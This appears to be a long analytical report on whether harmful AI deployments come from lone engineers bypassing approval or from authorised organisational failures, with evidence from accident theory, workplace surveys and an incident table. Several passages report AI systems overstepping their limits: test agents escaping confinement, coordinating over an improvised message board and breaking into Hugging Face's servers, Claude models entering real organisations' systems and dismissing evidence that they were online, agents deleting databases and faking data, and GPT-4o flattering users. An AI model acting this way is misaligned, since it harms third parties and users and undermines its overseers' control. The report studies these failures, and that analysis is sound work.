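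The fault began in training, when OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. The company believed that this signal, combined with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The update then went through the usual review. It scored well on automated tests, and a small sample of users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model at length before launch, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the formal launch tests measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh a few testers' unease against otherwise good results. It launched the update, and later said that this was the wrong decision.

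Two-person approval would have changed nothing here, since far more than two people approved the release. The testers had noticed something but had no power to block the launch and no measurements to support them. OpenAI said it would in future treat such behaviour problems as reasons to stop a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative. That remedy gives more weight to people who object to a release, rather than restricting engineers who want to release something without asking.

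### The OpenAI tests that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI models that were meant to be confined to a test environment broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts a platform for sharing models and data. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that it had been running an internal evaluation of hacking ability. It had left off the safeguards that protect its public products because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. The company later described the work as routine testing.

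No engineer had bypassed approval to start it. OpenAI also never intended to release the model that did most of the damage, so even a perfect review before public release would have come too late. The failure resulted from a series of ordinary decisions, most of which OpenAI described in its technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | The training and testing programme continued |
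| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service | Staff took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Staff had fixed the weaknesses they knew of | They resumed the evaluations |
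| 19 July | A new alert pointed to unusual account activity | Staff investigated and began stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | Investigators found evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation completely |

The decision to resume on 7 July mattered most, because the agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July and ran code on 41 of its production servers. The people who decided to resume lacked information that colleagues already had. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, and another team had seen signs of it a month earlier, but the leaders of the July response did not know it existed or understand why communication between the agents mattered. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe.

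The design of the evaluation made trouble more likely. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that none of the company's models had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. OpenAI had therefore set very persistent models to work for long periods on problems that they might have had no legitimate way to solve. It had also given many separate test runs the same credential for the software service.

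Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", though only "with the benefit of hindsight". That qualification is partly fair, because the alert on 27 June concerned suspicious network activity during a hacking test, which will produce plenty of such activity even when nothing is wrong. The failure to pass on what the responders had learned is harder to excuse. In any case, the on-call staff had the authority to let the run continue, and their advice was a judgement made within the rules.

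### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In the most serious one, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data.

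The tests used environments built by Irregular, a firm that Anthropic pays to help evaluate its models. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, they did, and neither company knew. Anthropic listed the checks that could have revealed the problem, including testing every possible connection before the work began, watching the logs live, and reading more of the records afterwards. These were ordinary precautions that somebody at either company could have ordered.

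A fourth incident, from January 2026, turned up in August among records that the first search had missed. About six months had passed before anyone noticed that a supposedly sealed environment was open. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment itself. Since April it had been running a large security drive, to which it moved roughly 150 product engineers. The priorities that company leaders set for the drive overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

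Anthropic has since revised part of its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values. Its later, more thorough assessment found that the models had also reasoned in a biased way, dismissing good evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. That shifts some of the responsibility from the test setup to the way Anthropic trains its models, but none to a rogue employee. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

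In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, staff deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 live internet access, with authorisation, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

### Why approved work goes wrong

Two theories of industrial accidents help explain how careful people come to approve dangerous things. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed one of them in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber rings meant to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. Vaughan found from the records that managers at NASA, the US space agency, had mostly followed the safety rules, although many people had assumed that they knowingly broke them to keep to a schedule.

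Her explanation was a gradual process she called the normalisation of deviance. In 1981 engineers found that hot gas had damaged a ring during a flight, which the design was not supposed to allow. They studied the damage, concluded that the safety margin was sufficient, and formally recorded the risk as acceptable. The next flights returned safely, which seemed to confirm their judgement. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with damage they had already accepted, so the standard shifted a little each time. People inside the programme came to see damage that would have alarmed an outsider as normal, and they had paperwork to justify it at every step.

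On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. They didn't have the kind of numbers that NASA's reviews required to prove their case. NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's own managers overruled them. OpenAI's testers were in a similar position in April 2025, although far less was at stake. They felt that something was wrong, but the people in favour of launching had data.

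Vaughan also described structural secrecy, in which the way an organisation divides its work keeps information from the people who need it, even though nobody is concealing anything. This fits the events at OpenAI that summer better than normalisation does. One team saw the message board, a second group of responders found it again, and the leaders handling the next incident did not know about it. Normalisation requires people to accept the same warning repeatedly until it stops worrying them, and a single decision to let a test continue is weak evidence of that. Anthropic has described a case closer to normalisation, in which human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use for longer than they should have.

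The psychologist James Reason gave a more general account in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). He distinguished accidents caused largely by one person, such as a fall from a ladder, from organisational accidents, which have many causes and involve people at several levels of a company. An organisational accident usually includes what Reason called an active failure, a mistake or broken rule by somebody close to the work that has an immediate effect. But this failure does harm only because of latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers and managers created earlier and that may have gone unnoticed for years.

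Reason pictured a company's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens when the holes line up and a hazard passes through every slice. At Google, the active failure was Milner's decision to record payload data and not to consult the lawyer. The holes were a manager who approved documents without reading them, a code review that covered only bugs, and a legal review that depended on the engineer remembering to ask for it. Anthropic's evaluations had little more than one layer of defence.

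Reason thought that companies blamed individuals partly because doing so was satisfying and convenient, and that it left the latent conditions in place for the next person. To judge whether blame is fair, he recommended the psychologist Neil Johnston's substitution test, which is to ask whether another competent and well-meaning person in the same position would have done the same thing. The test gives a mixed result for Milner. Plenty of engineers would have recorded only the networks' names and locations, but almost any engineer who had chosen to record everything would have met as little resistance as he did.

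### Both causes can be necessary

Milner's lone act still mattered, because without it there would have been no payload code for Google's inattentive managers to overlook. But if one manager had read the document and objected, the code would probably never have reached the cars. Both causes were necessary, which is roughly what the Canadian commissioner concluded when she blamed an engineer's careless error together with a lack of controls.

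Suppose that in any given year there is a 20 per cent chance that an engineer attempts a harmful change without approval, and that the company's checks miss half of such attempts. The chance of harm is then 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 per cent. Halving either the chance of an attempt or the share that the checks miss reduces it to 5 per cent. There is therefore no reason to call one factor the real cause, and a company should start with whichever is easier to reduce. In practice the factors also affect each other, because engineers who see managers approve documents without reading them learn that approval is a formality.

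There is still an argument for starting with the organisation. Unlike stricter limits on individual engineers, better checks on what a system does would also catch some of the harmful changes that managers approve. Only such checks could have caught GPT-4o and the 2026 tests.

These cases are weaker evidence than they look, because authorised decisions are much easier to document. They produce meeting notes, launch reviews and emails, which a regulator can demand and a company can publish. The FCC could show that Milner's colleagues had been in a position to know because he had written everything down and sent it to them. An engineer who acted alone would leave fewer records, and a company that quietly reversed the change would have little reason to announce it. The Google and Volkswagen cases are also famous partly because the companies' first explanations were discredited, and a case in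 which a company correctly blamed one engineer would attract less attention.

There is also a bias in the other direction. Other companies have the same interest xAI had in blaming an individual, so some incidents they attribute to rogue employees were probably not one person's work alone. Nobody has measured either bias, and it is hard to guess which is larger.

Even a complete list of harmful deployments could mislead readers about the risk of bypassing approval, because companies make far more approved changes than unapproved ones. Suppose a company makes 1,000 approved changes a year, of which 1 per cent cause harm, and 20 unapproved changes, of which 10 per cent cause harm. Ten of its twelve harmful changes would be authorised, but an unapproved change would be ten times as likely to cause harm. Its managers would therefore have good reason to worry about unapproved changes, even though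 most of its unsafe deployments were authorised. These figures are invented, and the real difference in risk could be larger or nonexistent.

Reason himself came to recognise a weakness in organisational explanations. Latent conditions such as tight budgets, unclear responsibilities and poor communication exist in every company, including those that never have an accident, so finding them does not prove that they caused anything. The evidence is stronger than usual in OpenAI's case, because its report identifies specific warnings, their dates and people who did not receive them. A general complaint that an AI company moves too fast may well be true, but it applies to good releases as well as bad ones and so does not explain the difference.

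## The view that slow approval causes bypassing

Slow approval is one of the few latent conditions a company can easily measure and fix. People who blame it for bypasses think most engineers who skip approval are conscientious people trying to do their jobs, who stop asking because an answer takes a week or comes from a committee that has never worked on the system they want to change.

Most of the evidence comes from ordinary offices, research laboratories and software teams, and much of it is older than today's AI models.

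### Why careful people work around the rules

For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. Their decisions depended heavily on how much trouble they expected a rule to cause them and what they thought they would gain by following it. Beautement and colleagues concluded that people comply up to a point and then comply less. They called this limited tolerance a compliance budget, and suggested that companies use it where compliance matters most.

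On this view, a sensible approval rule can fail because delays add up. A two-minute approval step is a small burden on its own, but an engineer who has already been through five that day may skip the sixth, and that step could be the one that protects the chatbot's prompt.

*Learning from “Shadow Security”* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analyses 118 interviews, each about 50 minutes long, with staff of a single multinational in the US and UK. The interviewers asked staff what they knew about the company's security policies and what it was like to work under them. Many staff admitted to breaking rules, although the interviewers hadn't encouraged them to.

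All 118 of these employees understood that the information they handled was sensitive, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. But 47 described security measures that slowed their work, and 38 had at times made their own arrangements because IT support was slow or access took too long to set up. Thirteen mentioned staff using colleagues' accounts. One new team member used other people's logins for about four months after joining, and got his own access only when he was about to leave.

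Kirlappos and colleagues call such arrangements shadow security, by analogy with shadow IT, because the people who made them were usually still trying to be safe. One employee carried files on an unencrypted memory stick but deleted them afterwards. The researchers warn that habits like this give staff a false sense of security, because they don't know all the risks the company faces.

Few of these workarounds were secret within the team. Borrowing a login, for example, requires a colleague who will lend one. Line managers tolerated the workarounds because they, like their staff, cared more about getting work done than about security, and the three managers in the study said they had never had security training. Eight people said that security concerns they or others had raised seemed to go unnoticed, which gave them little reason to raise more.

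The study is better evidence of why employees break rules than of how often they do. The participants volunteered in response to a company newsletter, and the counts record how many people brought up a subject, not how often they broke a rule. Many worked in jobs such as marketing, finance and customer service, and could not have changed a live product. A related paper, *Comply or die is dead*, examined 126 employees' reasons for ignoring security policies and also emphasised that the policies conflicted with productive work. But the two papers appear to share many of their interviews, so their findings aren't independent.

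### Skunkworks and bootlegging

The original skunkworks was a secluded department that Kelly Johnson founded in 1943 at the aircraft maker Lockheed. In *Path dependency in unplanned R&D*, Augsdörfer (2004) complains that other writers use "skunk work" as a synonym for bootlegging, although Lockheed's management had approved Johnson's department. The difference matters because managers who know about a skunkworks can decide which checks its members must still go through.

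Augsdörfer describes a case of bootlegging at the drug company Beecham. In 1982 a senior researcher, Dr Cook, wanted to try a filter designed for dairy products and fruit juice on a problem in drug manufacturing. His manager said no, but Cook and his team worked on the idea in secret for twelve months, with help from the filter's supplier. Beecham eventually spent tens of millions of pounds on a factory that used it.

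To find out how common bootlegging was, Augsdörfer did 123 interviews at 57 companies in England, France and Germany, usually with both the head of research and a bootlegger. He estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of researchers bootlegged, and that they spent 5 to 10 per cent of their working hours on it. Multiplying the two gives at most 1 per cent of a laboratory's research time. He thought even this might be too high, because people liked to show off about their secret projects. Most of the work was modest, such as testing whether an idea was feasible before proposing it, or improving an existing product.

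*Going Underground* (Criscuolo, Salter and Ter Wal, 2014) studies one large technology company, given the pseudonym Neptune, where researchers had to account for their time project by project and managers audited the results. An anonymous survey in 2010 went to all 600 senior scientists and engineers on the company's technical career ladder. Of the 408 replies, 238 were complete enough to analyse. The survey asked people how far they agreed with statements such as "I am running several pet projects", and how much of a typical week they spent on unofficial work. The paper compares their answers with the innovation ratings that committees of managers gave each person every year.

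People who scored one standard deviation above average on the bootlegging questions were 6 per cent more likely to get the top rating. Those who had spent 23 per cent of their time on hidden work three years earlier, instead of the average 14 per cent, were 17 per cent more likely to get it. Hidden work in 2007 predicted ratings in 2010, but ratings from 2008 and 2009 did not predict hidden work in 2010, which suggests that the link did not arise because successful researchers were freer to bootleg. The benefit appeared only in units that already innovated well or where many colleagues also bootlegged.

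Neptune's average of 14 per cent is more than ten times Augsdörfer's estimate for a whole laboratory. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in definition and sampling, because Criscuolo and colleagues asked only senior specialists about any side project outside their formal work plans.

Neither study measures the risk to users, because hidden research doesn't in itself bypass approval. But both show why a company might hesitate to eliminate all unofficial work. Some of it produces things the company wants, and the people doing it may be among its best employees.

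### Whether outside approval prevents failures

Workarounds might be an acceptable price for slow approval if it prevented many failures. DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research group now owned by Google, studies how software teams work, and has looked for this benefit without finding it. (DevOps is the practice of having the people who write software and the people who run it work closely together.)

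DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019) found that survey respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if their organisations required outside approval for significant changes. This approval came from someone outside the team, such as a senior manager or a change advisory board, a committee that reviews proposed changes. DORA sorts respondents into low, medium, high and elite performers, using measures such as how often they release software, how long a change takes to go live, how quickly they restore service after a failure and what share of their changes fail. The report found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower share of failed changes.

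The 2.6 figure is less impressive than it seems, because several of the measures are about speed, and a board that takes a week to approve a change slows delivery almost by definition. The result on failed changes matters more, because these boards are meant to prevent them.

DORA hypothesizes that teams that need a board's permission for each release save up their changes and release many at once. These larger releases are riskier, and when one fails, the team has more changes to search through for the cause. DORA reports that its data supported this hypothesis.

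*Accelerate* (2018), an earlier book by Forsgren, Humble and the writer Gene Kim, reached a similar conclusion. In a passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, they say that outside approval was associated with slower delivery and recovery but had no correlation with the rate of failed changes. They call it "worse than having no change approval process at all", which is too strong a conclusion to draw from a missing correlation. One sentence in the 2019 report says that heavyweight approval was "negatively correlated" with failure rates in earlier research. Taken literally, that means approval was associated with fewer failures. It is probably a slip, because DORA cites the same research a few lines later to support the opposite conclusion.

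The report cites six years of data from more than 31,000 professionals. The results on approval processes must come from far fewer people, because DORA created its measures of heavyweight and clear approval processes for the 2019 edition.

### A faster approved route

DORA agrees that no one person should control a change from start to finish. Its *Streamlining change approval* recommends that a colleague on the same team review each change while the work is still in progress. Automated tests run on every change, and monitoring catches problems soon after release. Software can also enforce limits that no colleague may waive, such as blocking any change that would raise computing costs above a set amount.

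Under this scheme the board coordinates teams, helps them improve their procedures and decides questions of business risk, such as whether to launch early, but no longer examines individual changes. DORA reasons that people far removed from a change may not understand what it will do. It also advises companies to pick out high-risk changes for extra scrutiny, because treating every change alike leaves reviewers little time for the ones that need it. The ordinary process should be fast and reliable enough that engineers can use it even in an emergency.

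The engineer who loosened the support chatbot's prompt on a Saturday skipped approval because her reviewer was offline. With DORA's approach, she would submit the new wording and software would test it on a few hundred stored conversations, including some in which the chatbot should refuse. Any teammate on duty could look at the results and approve the change. The tests would quite likely show that the chatbot had started answering questions it shouldn't, and because the process would take twenty minutes, she would have no reason to bypass it.

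Explaining the rules better may also help, and takes much less work. DORA found that respondents were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers if they knew the steps for getting a change approved and were confident of getting it through in good time.

The same approach can work for bootlegging. Imperial College Business School's *Multinationals are rich in R&D talent* describes a company, apparently the one called Neptune, whose leaders hadn't known how much time staff spent on hidden projects. Once they found out, they created seed funding for researchers' early ideas, and some of the funded work led to new products. The school doesn't report whether hidden work declined as a result.

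Peer review works only if reviewers have time to read the changes, and AI coding tools have made that harder. In the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*, DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals and found that teams that used more AI delivered more software, but their delivery was less stable. DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that the gain in speed was "not a huge improvement". Google Cloud (2025) blamed the instability on companies making more changes without strong automated testing and fast feedback.

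Baolin and Harvey's *Balancing AI tensions* draws on 1,110 written comments from Google engineers in the third quarter of 2025. An author can generate an enormous change in minutes with AI, but a colleague is still expected to check every line. One engineer wrote that reviewing someone else's code "is so much harder than writing it". Baolin and Harvey recommend making smaller changes and giving authors AI feedback before a human reviews their work. Models have improved since then, which could ease the load on reviewers or add to it. If reviewers fall behind, peer review could become as slow as the board it replaced, or reviewers could start approving code without reading it.

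### Weaknesses in the evidence

DORA's data come from people describing their own organisations and can't show whether approval boards cause failures. A company may set up a board because it has had several bad outages. Boards would then be more common at companies with many failures, even if each board prevented some. Banks, hospitals and government agencies often have to use formal approval and may also run old systems that break easily, which could also hide a real benefit of approval.

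Neither the office interviews nor DORA's surveys measured whether software teams with faster approval have fewer bypasses, which is the claim that matters here. The interviews suggest that slow procedures lead to workarounds, and the surveys suggest that outside approval doesn't reduce failures.

Neptune comes closest to a direct test, and the result fits this view poorly. Partway through the study, the company began selecting early-stage ideas more strictly, and staff complained that the new system left no room for the unexpected. If extra process makes people hide more work, they should have spent more time on hidden projects, but the average time they reported fell. Those who hid more work instead became less likely to get the top rating. The figures for the earlier period relied on memory, and stricter rules give people more reason to under-report, even in an anonymous survey. Still,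 the new rules seem to have reduced hidden work overall.

The best-known cases of lone engineers don't clearly support this view either, because the published accounts of the February edit at xAI and of Levandowski's altered cars don't mention a long wait for approval.

Another problem is that DORA's failure rate doesn't measure how much harm each failure does. Its surveys count a change as failed if it harms a service and somebody then has to fix or reverse it. Suppose two companies each make 1,000 changes a year and 50 fail at each, a rate of 5 per cent. At one company, all 50 cause outages that engineers fix within the hour. At the other, 49 do, and the last publishes the weights of a dangerous model. An approval board that prevented only the last kind of failure would barely affect DORA's figures, but it might be well worth the delay.

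Some AI harms can't be undone, because a company can't recall weights that strangers have already downloaded or reverse what an agent did inside another company's systems. Slow outside review is also less disruptive when it applies to a few major releases a year rather than to daily edits. DORA's advice to give risky changes extra scrutiny is compatible with such review, so DORA disagrees less with people who favour strict approval than it first appears.

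It is hard to tell which changes are risky. Software that sorted changes by size would have let through the one-line February edit to Grok's prompt, and OpenAI's automated tests did not detect GPT-4o's flattery.

### When the answer should be no

A faster approval route mainly helps engineers who would have received approval anyway. It does less for those who bypass approval because they have been refused or expect to be. Dr Cook's manager refused him immediately, and the refusal led him to work in secret. A senior product developer at Neptune told Criscuolo and colleagues that it was wrong to ask management about new ideas "because they all say no". Engineers who adopt unapproved AI agents may think the same way. Mark Hoffman, who leads a research unit at the software company Asana, told Verdict that many of them expect to be refused if they ask, so they ask forgiveness afterwards.

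Faster approval could prevent most bypasses without preventing most of the harm they cause. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that engineers at a company make 100 unapproved changes a year, of which a reviewer would have approved 70 and rejected 30. If 2 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second cause harm, the company should expect 1.4 harmful changes from the first and 6 from the second. If a faster route brings all 70 acceptable changes into the approved process, bypasses fall by 70 per cent. But the number of harmful changes falls by at most 19 per cent, and only if the quick review catches every harmful change among the 70.

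That is probably too pessimistic, because a quick refusal is better than a slow one. An engineer who is refused within an hour and told why has invested less in the idea and can revise it or appeal. Her request also alerts the company to what she wants to do. Reducing the number of harmless bypasses also makes the others easier to spot. Kirlappos and colleagues point out that widespread rule-breaking creates noise in which signs of an attack are hard to detect. A security team can investigate each borrowed login if hardly anyone borrows them, but one more does not stand out at a company where dozens of people do so every week.

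Pressure to approve quickly can also make reviewers less willing to refuse. A reviewer judged on turnaround has a reason to say yes, since approving takes one click and rejecting may start an argument with a teammate. Peer review adds to this pressure because the reviewer sits with the author, shares the deadline and will want her own changes approved next week. A remote board is slower and knows less about the system, but its members have less to lose by refusing.

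Dr Cook was right about the filter, but companies tend to give researchers examples of bootlegging that succeeded. An engineer who is just as confident but wrong could also turn to bootlegging after a refusal, and if she still has access to the prompt, it would take her less than twelve months.

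## How often engineers bypass approval

There is no public count of unilateral bypasses at AI companies. A company could make a partial count by comparing its production systems with its approval records and investigating every change that lacks approval. This would still miss edits like the one at xAI in February 2025, which apparently went through review without anyone noticing the line that mattered. It would also miss failed attempts unless the company's software logged them. Outsiders have less information and must rely on surveys about AI at work, statistics on data breaches, and databases of reported incidents.

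### What executives and employees report

The survey figure that sounds most relevant is from the consultancy EY, whose *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports that 52 per cent of department-level AI initiatives "are operating without formal approval or oversight". The polling firm Atomik Research surveyed 500 US business leaders online between 30 January and 17 February 2026. All worked in the technology industry, at director level or above, in organisations with at least 5,000 employees. EY gives a margin of error of 4 percentage points.

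The 52 per cent is the executives' estimate of a share of projects, not a share of engineers who broke a rule. EY's announcement does not give the wording of the question, so it is unclear what counted as an initiative. Buying a meeting summariser might count the same as releasing a chatbot to customers. "Approval or oversight" also combines two different things, so the figure may include projects that a department head agreed to without any formal process. The margin of error covers only chance variation in who answered. It does not cover mistakes by directors at very large companies who may not know what other departments are doing, and they are least likely to know about projects that nobody oversees. EY also sells advice on managing AI, so it has an interest in finding that companies manage it badly.

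Other answers in the same poll suggest that much of the 52 per cent may reflect company policy. About 85 per cent of the executives said their organisation put speed to market first and managed risks along the way, while 15 per cent said it prioritised exhaustive checks before launch. Only half said their AI governance or ethics leaders could halt an important project on their own authority.

Some companies have no formal policy on AI agents for an engineer to bypass. In August and September 2025, EY also surveyed 975 senior executives at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. According to Insurance Journal, two-thirds of the companies let employees build or deploy their own AI agents in some form, and only 60 per cent of those had formal, organisation-wide policies for it. Roughly 27 per cent of all the companies therefore let staff build or deploy agents without such a policy.

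Other surveys ask employees about their own behaviour. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the professional services firm KPMG. It asked whether they had "used AI in ways that contravene policies and guidelines", wording that also appears in their *Trust in AI global insights 2025 Australia snapshot* (2025). *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper about finding unapproved AI tools on company computers, reports that 44 per cent of employees worldwide said they had, and that 61 per cent had avoided revealing when they used AI. People who hide their AI use from employers may also hide some of it from researchers, so 44 per cent could be too low.

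BlackFog, a data-security vendor, surveyed 2,000 employees of UK and US companies with more than 500 staff. It found that 49 per cent used AI tools their employer had not approved, and 51 per cent had connected AI tools to other work systems without the IT department's approval or oversight (IT Brief New Zealand, *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed*, 2026). UpGuard, another security vendor, puts the share of workers using unapproved tools at more than 80 per cent, according to CIO Dive. Both vendors sell protection against the problem they measured, and the gap between their figures suggests that the result depends heavily on whom a survey asks and how.

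These percentages are easy to misuse because they have different denominators. KESQ's *79% of company execs say employees work around their AI governance policies* (2026) gives a share of executives, who could all be right even if only one employee at each company worked around the policies. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* puts incidents involving shadow AI at 43 per cent, up from 20 per cent in 2025, but IBM's study covers organisations that have already had a data breach.

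Figures can also change meaning between a report and its publicity. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that 45 per cent of employees regularly used AI on company devices, whether or not their employers had approved it. It defined regular use as at least once every 15 days. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), instead said that use of unapproved shadow AI had tripled to 45 per cent. The report gives different figures for unapproved use. Of the people using AI on company devices, 67 per cent did so through non-company accounts, and at the average company more than 15 per cent of users had unauthorised AI extensions in their browsers.

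### From chatbots to live systems

Using an unapproved chatbot is weak evidence that someone would change a live system without approval. Almost any office worker can open a chatbot in a browser, but only people with production access can edit a system prompt. Those people know that customers depend on the system and that a log may record their changes.

Many users of unapproved tools also lacked an approved alternative or a clear rule. In BlackFog's survey, 63 per cent thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company offered no approved option. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites an IBM finding from 2025 that only 37 per cent of organisations had policies to manage AI or detect shadow AI. It also says that Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 only after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot.

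Surveys of this kind count the people who have used an unapproved tool, so an employee who did so once is counted the same as one who does so every hour. Estimating how often unsafe changes reach production would require knowing how many attempts each person makes in a year.

A few vendor surveys ask about behaviour closer to live systems. BlackFog's 51 per cent who connected AI tools to work systems could include someone who only linked a note-taking tool to her calendar. Okta, which sells software for managing logins, reports in *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) that 16 per cent of employees routinely share login credentials and passwords with AI tools. That is more serious, because a tool with a password may be able to act on the system behind it. In a survey commissioned by Checkmarx, which sells security testing for software, 75 per cent of respondents admitted that they often or sometimes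 knowingly deploy vulnerable code, according to *Survey Surfaces Depth of DevSecOps Crisis in the Age of AI*. Those changes do reach production, but many companies decide to ship software with known flaws and fix them later, so a manager may well have approved the deployment.

In BlackFog's survey, 60 per cent agreed that unsanctioned AI tools were worth the security risk if they helped people work faster or meet deadlines. Among presidents and top executives, 69 per cent believed that speed matters more than privacy or security, compared with 37 per cent of administrative staff. ChannelBuzz.ca's *68% of security leaders admit to unauthorized AI usage* (2025) suggests that even the people responsible for enforcing the rules often break them. Engineers probably won't take approval very seriously if the people who grant it care this little about it.

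### Violations that investigators recorded

Verizon's breach data come from incident records rather than from people's admissions in a survey. Nearly a hundred organisations, including forensic firms, insurers and police forces, supplied records of incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. The records included more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, meaning cases in which data reached someone not authorised to have it.

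Insiders deliberately misused their access in 766 of these breaches, or just under 4 per cent. Mistakes, such as sending data to the wrong person or leaving a database open, accounted for nearly 9 per cent. Among the deliberate cases, convenience was a motive in 60 per cent, money in 33 per cent and a grudge in 4 per cent. Verizon's typical example of convenience is an employee who emails company data to a personal account so they can work from home.

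This supports the idea that people who break rules are usually trying to get their work done. Verizon counts only breaches, so its data can't show how often engineers bypass approval. An engineer who rewrote a chatbot's prompt without permission would not appear in the data unless the chatbot then leaked something. Verizon also notes that the figures can change from year to year depending on which organisations contribute and how well they detect insiders.

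Several of Verizon's contributors have observed that a small group of people commits a large share of policy violations. An average doesn't show this concentration. Suppose everyone at one company breaks a rule once in ten years, while at another company one engineer in a hundred breaks it ten times a year and nobody else does. Both companies have the same average, but the second could solve most of its problem by finding a few people.

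### What incident databases contain

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harms and near misses involving AI, and had reached record number 1828 by mid-November 2026. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, sorts new records by theme in quarterly roundups. The four roundups from August 2025 to July 2026 span 466 records, from number 1153 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2025) to 1618 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026). The last two, for February to July 2026, cover 257 records on themes from scams to robotaxi crashes, and neither has a theme for staff who bypassed approval.

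That absence is not evidence that bypasses are rare. Atherton warns that the themes do not measure how often harms happen, because the database reflects what its editors looked for. The May to July roundup, for example, contains a cluster of records from Kosovo because Atherton noticed some fake election videos there and then searched local news for earlier cases. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) for February to April describes the public record as a fraction of what goes unreported.

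The OECD runs a monitor that had gathered about 17,600 AI incidents and hazards from news articles by September 2026. It misses any event that journalists don't cover. The reliance on news coverage also makes growth in the totals hard to interpret. Globaia, citing Stanford's *AI Index*, reports that the AI Incident Database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025, but AI use and press interest in its failures both grew enormously over those years.

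### Known cases since 2023

The table below lists 20 cases in which a company's or institution's own AI product, test or internal use of AI did harm or got out of control. It excludes misuse of public chatbots, such as for scams, and the alleged sabotage at ByteDance, which the company said did not affect its online services. A product that a company launched counts as authorised unless a published account suggests that someone skipped approval, so the table probably overstates the number of authorised cases.

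The OECD's monitor lists a coding agent that destroyed a live database (*Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, 2025) and a model that erased customers' files (*OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, 2026). Tilo (2026) reports in *Meta discloses another AI model that went rogue* that a Meta model got online and hacked another firm.

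A case can be hard to classify even when the facts are fairly well known. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026), an AI agent inside Meta posted inaccurate technical advice without approval, and an employee who followed it exposed sensitive data to colleagues for nearly two hours. According to the database, Meta replied that the engineer could have avoided the problem by knowing better or doing other checks. By that account the engineer was careless, but the engineer bypassed approval only if Meta's rules required someone else to approve the change.

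| Kind | Case | Reason for the classification |
|---|---|---|
| Lone bypass | Grok brings up "white genocide" in unrelated replies, May 2025 | xAI said somebody got around its prompt review |
| Authorised decision | GPT-4o flatters users, April 2025 | The update passed OpenAI's launch review |
| Authorised decision | Replit's agent deletes a company's database, July 2025 | OECD names the company's founder as the user |
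| Authorised decision | Meta's support bot helps intruders take over Instagram accounts, May 2026 | Atherton lists it as Meta's own bot |
| Authorised decision | GPT-5.6 deletes users' files, July 2026 | OpenAI had warned of possible risks, according to OECD |
| Authorised decision | OpenAI's test agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Staff let the tests continue and later resumed them |
| Authorised decision | Claude Mythos 5 takes unauthorised actions online in a UK government test, July 2026 | Staff deliberately gave it internet access |
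| Misconfiguration | Claude models enter real organisations' systems during tests, disclosed in 2026 | Neither company involved knew the connection was open |
| Misconfiguration | Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, exposes private messages, January 2026 | Atherton describes an exposed database |
| Misconfiguration | An OpenAI research model gains limited internet access, September 2026 | The model exploited a configuration error |
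| Unclear | Grok's prompt tells it to ignore criticism of Musk and Trump, February 2025 | Reviewers apparently approved the edit without noticing the line |
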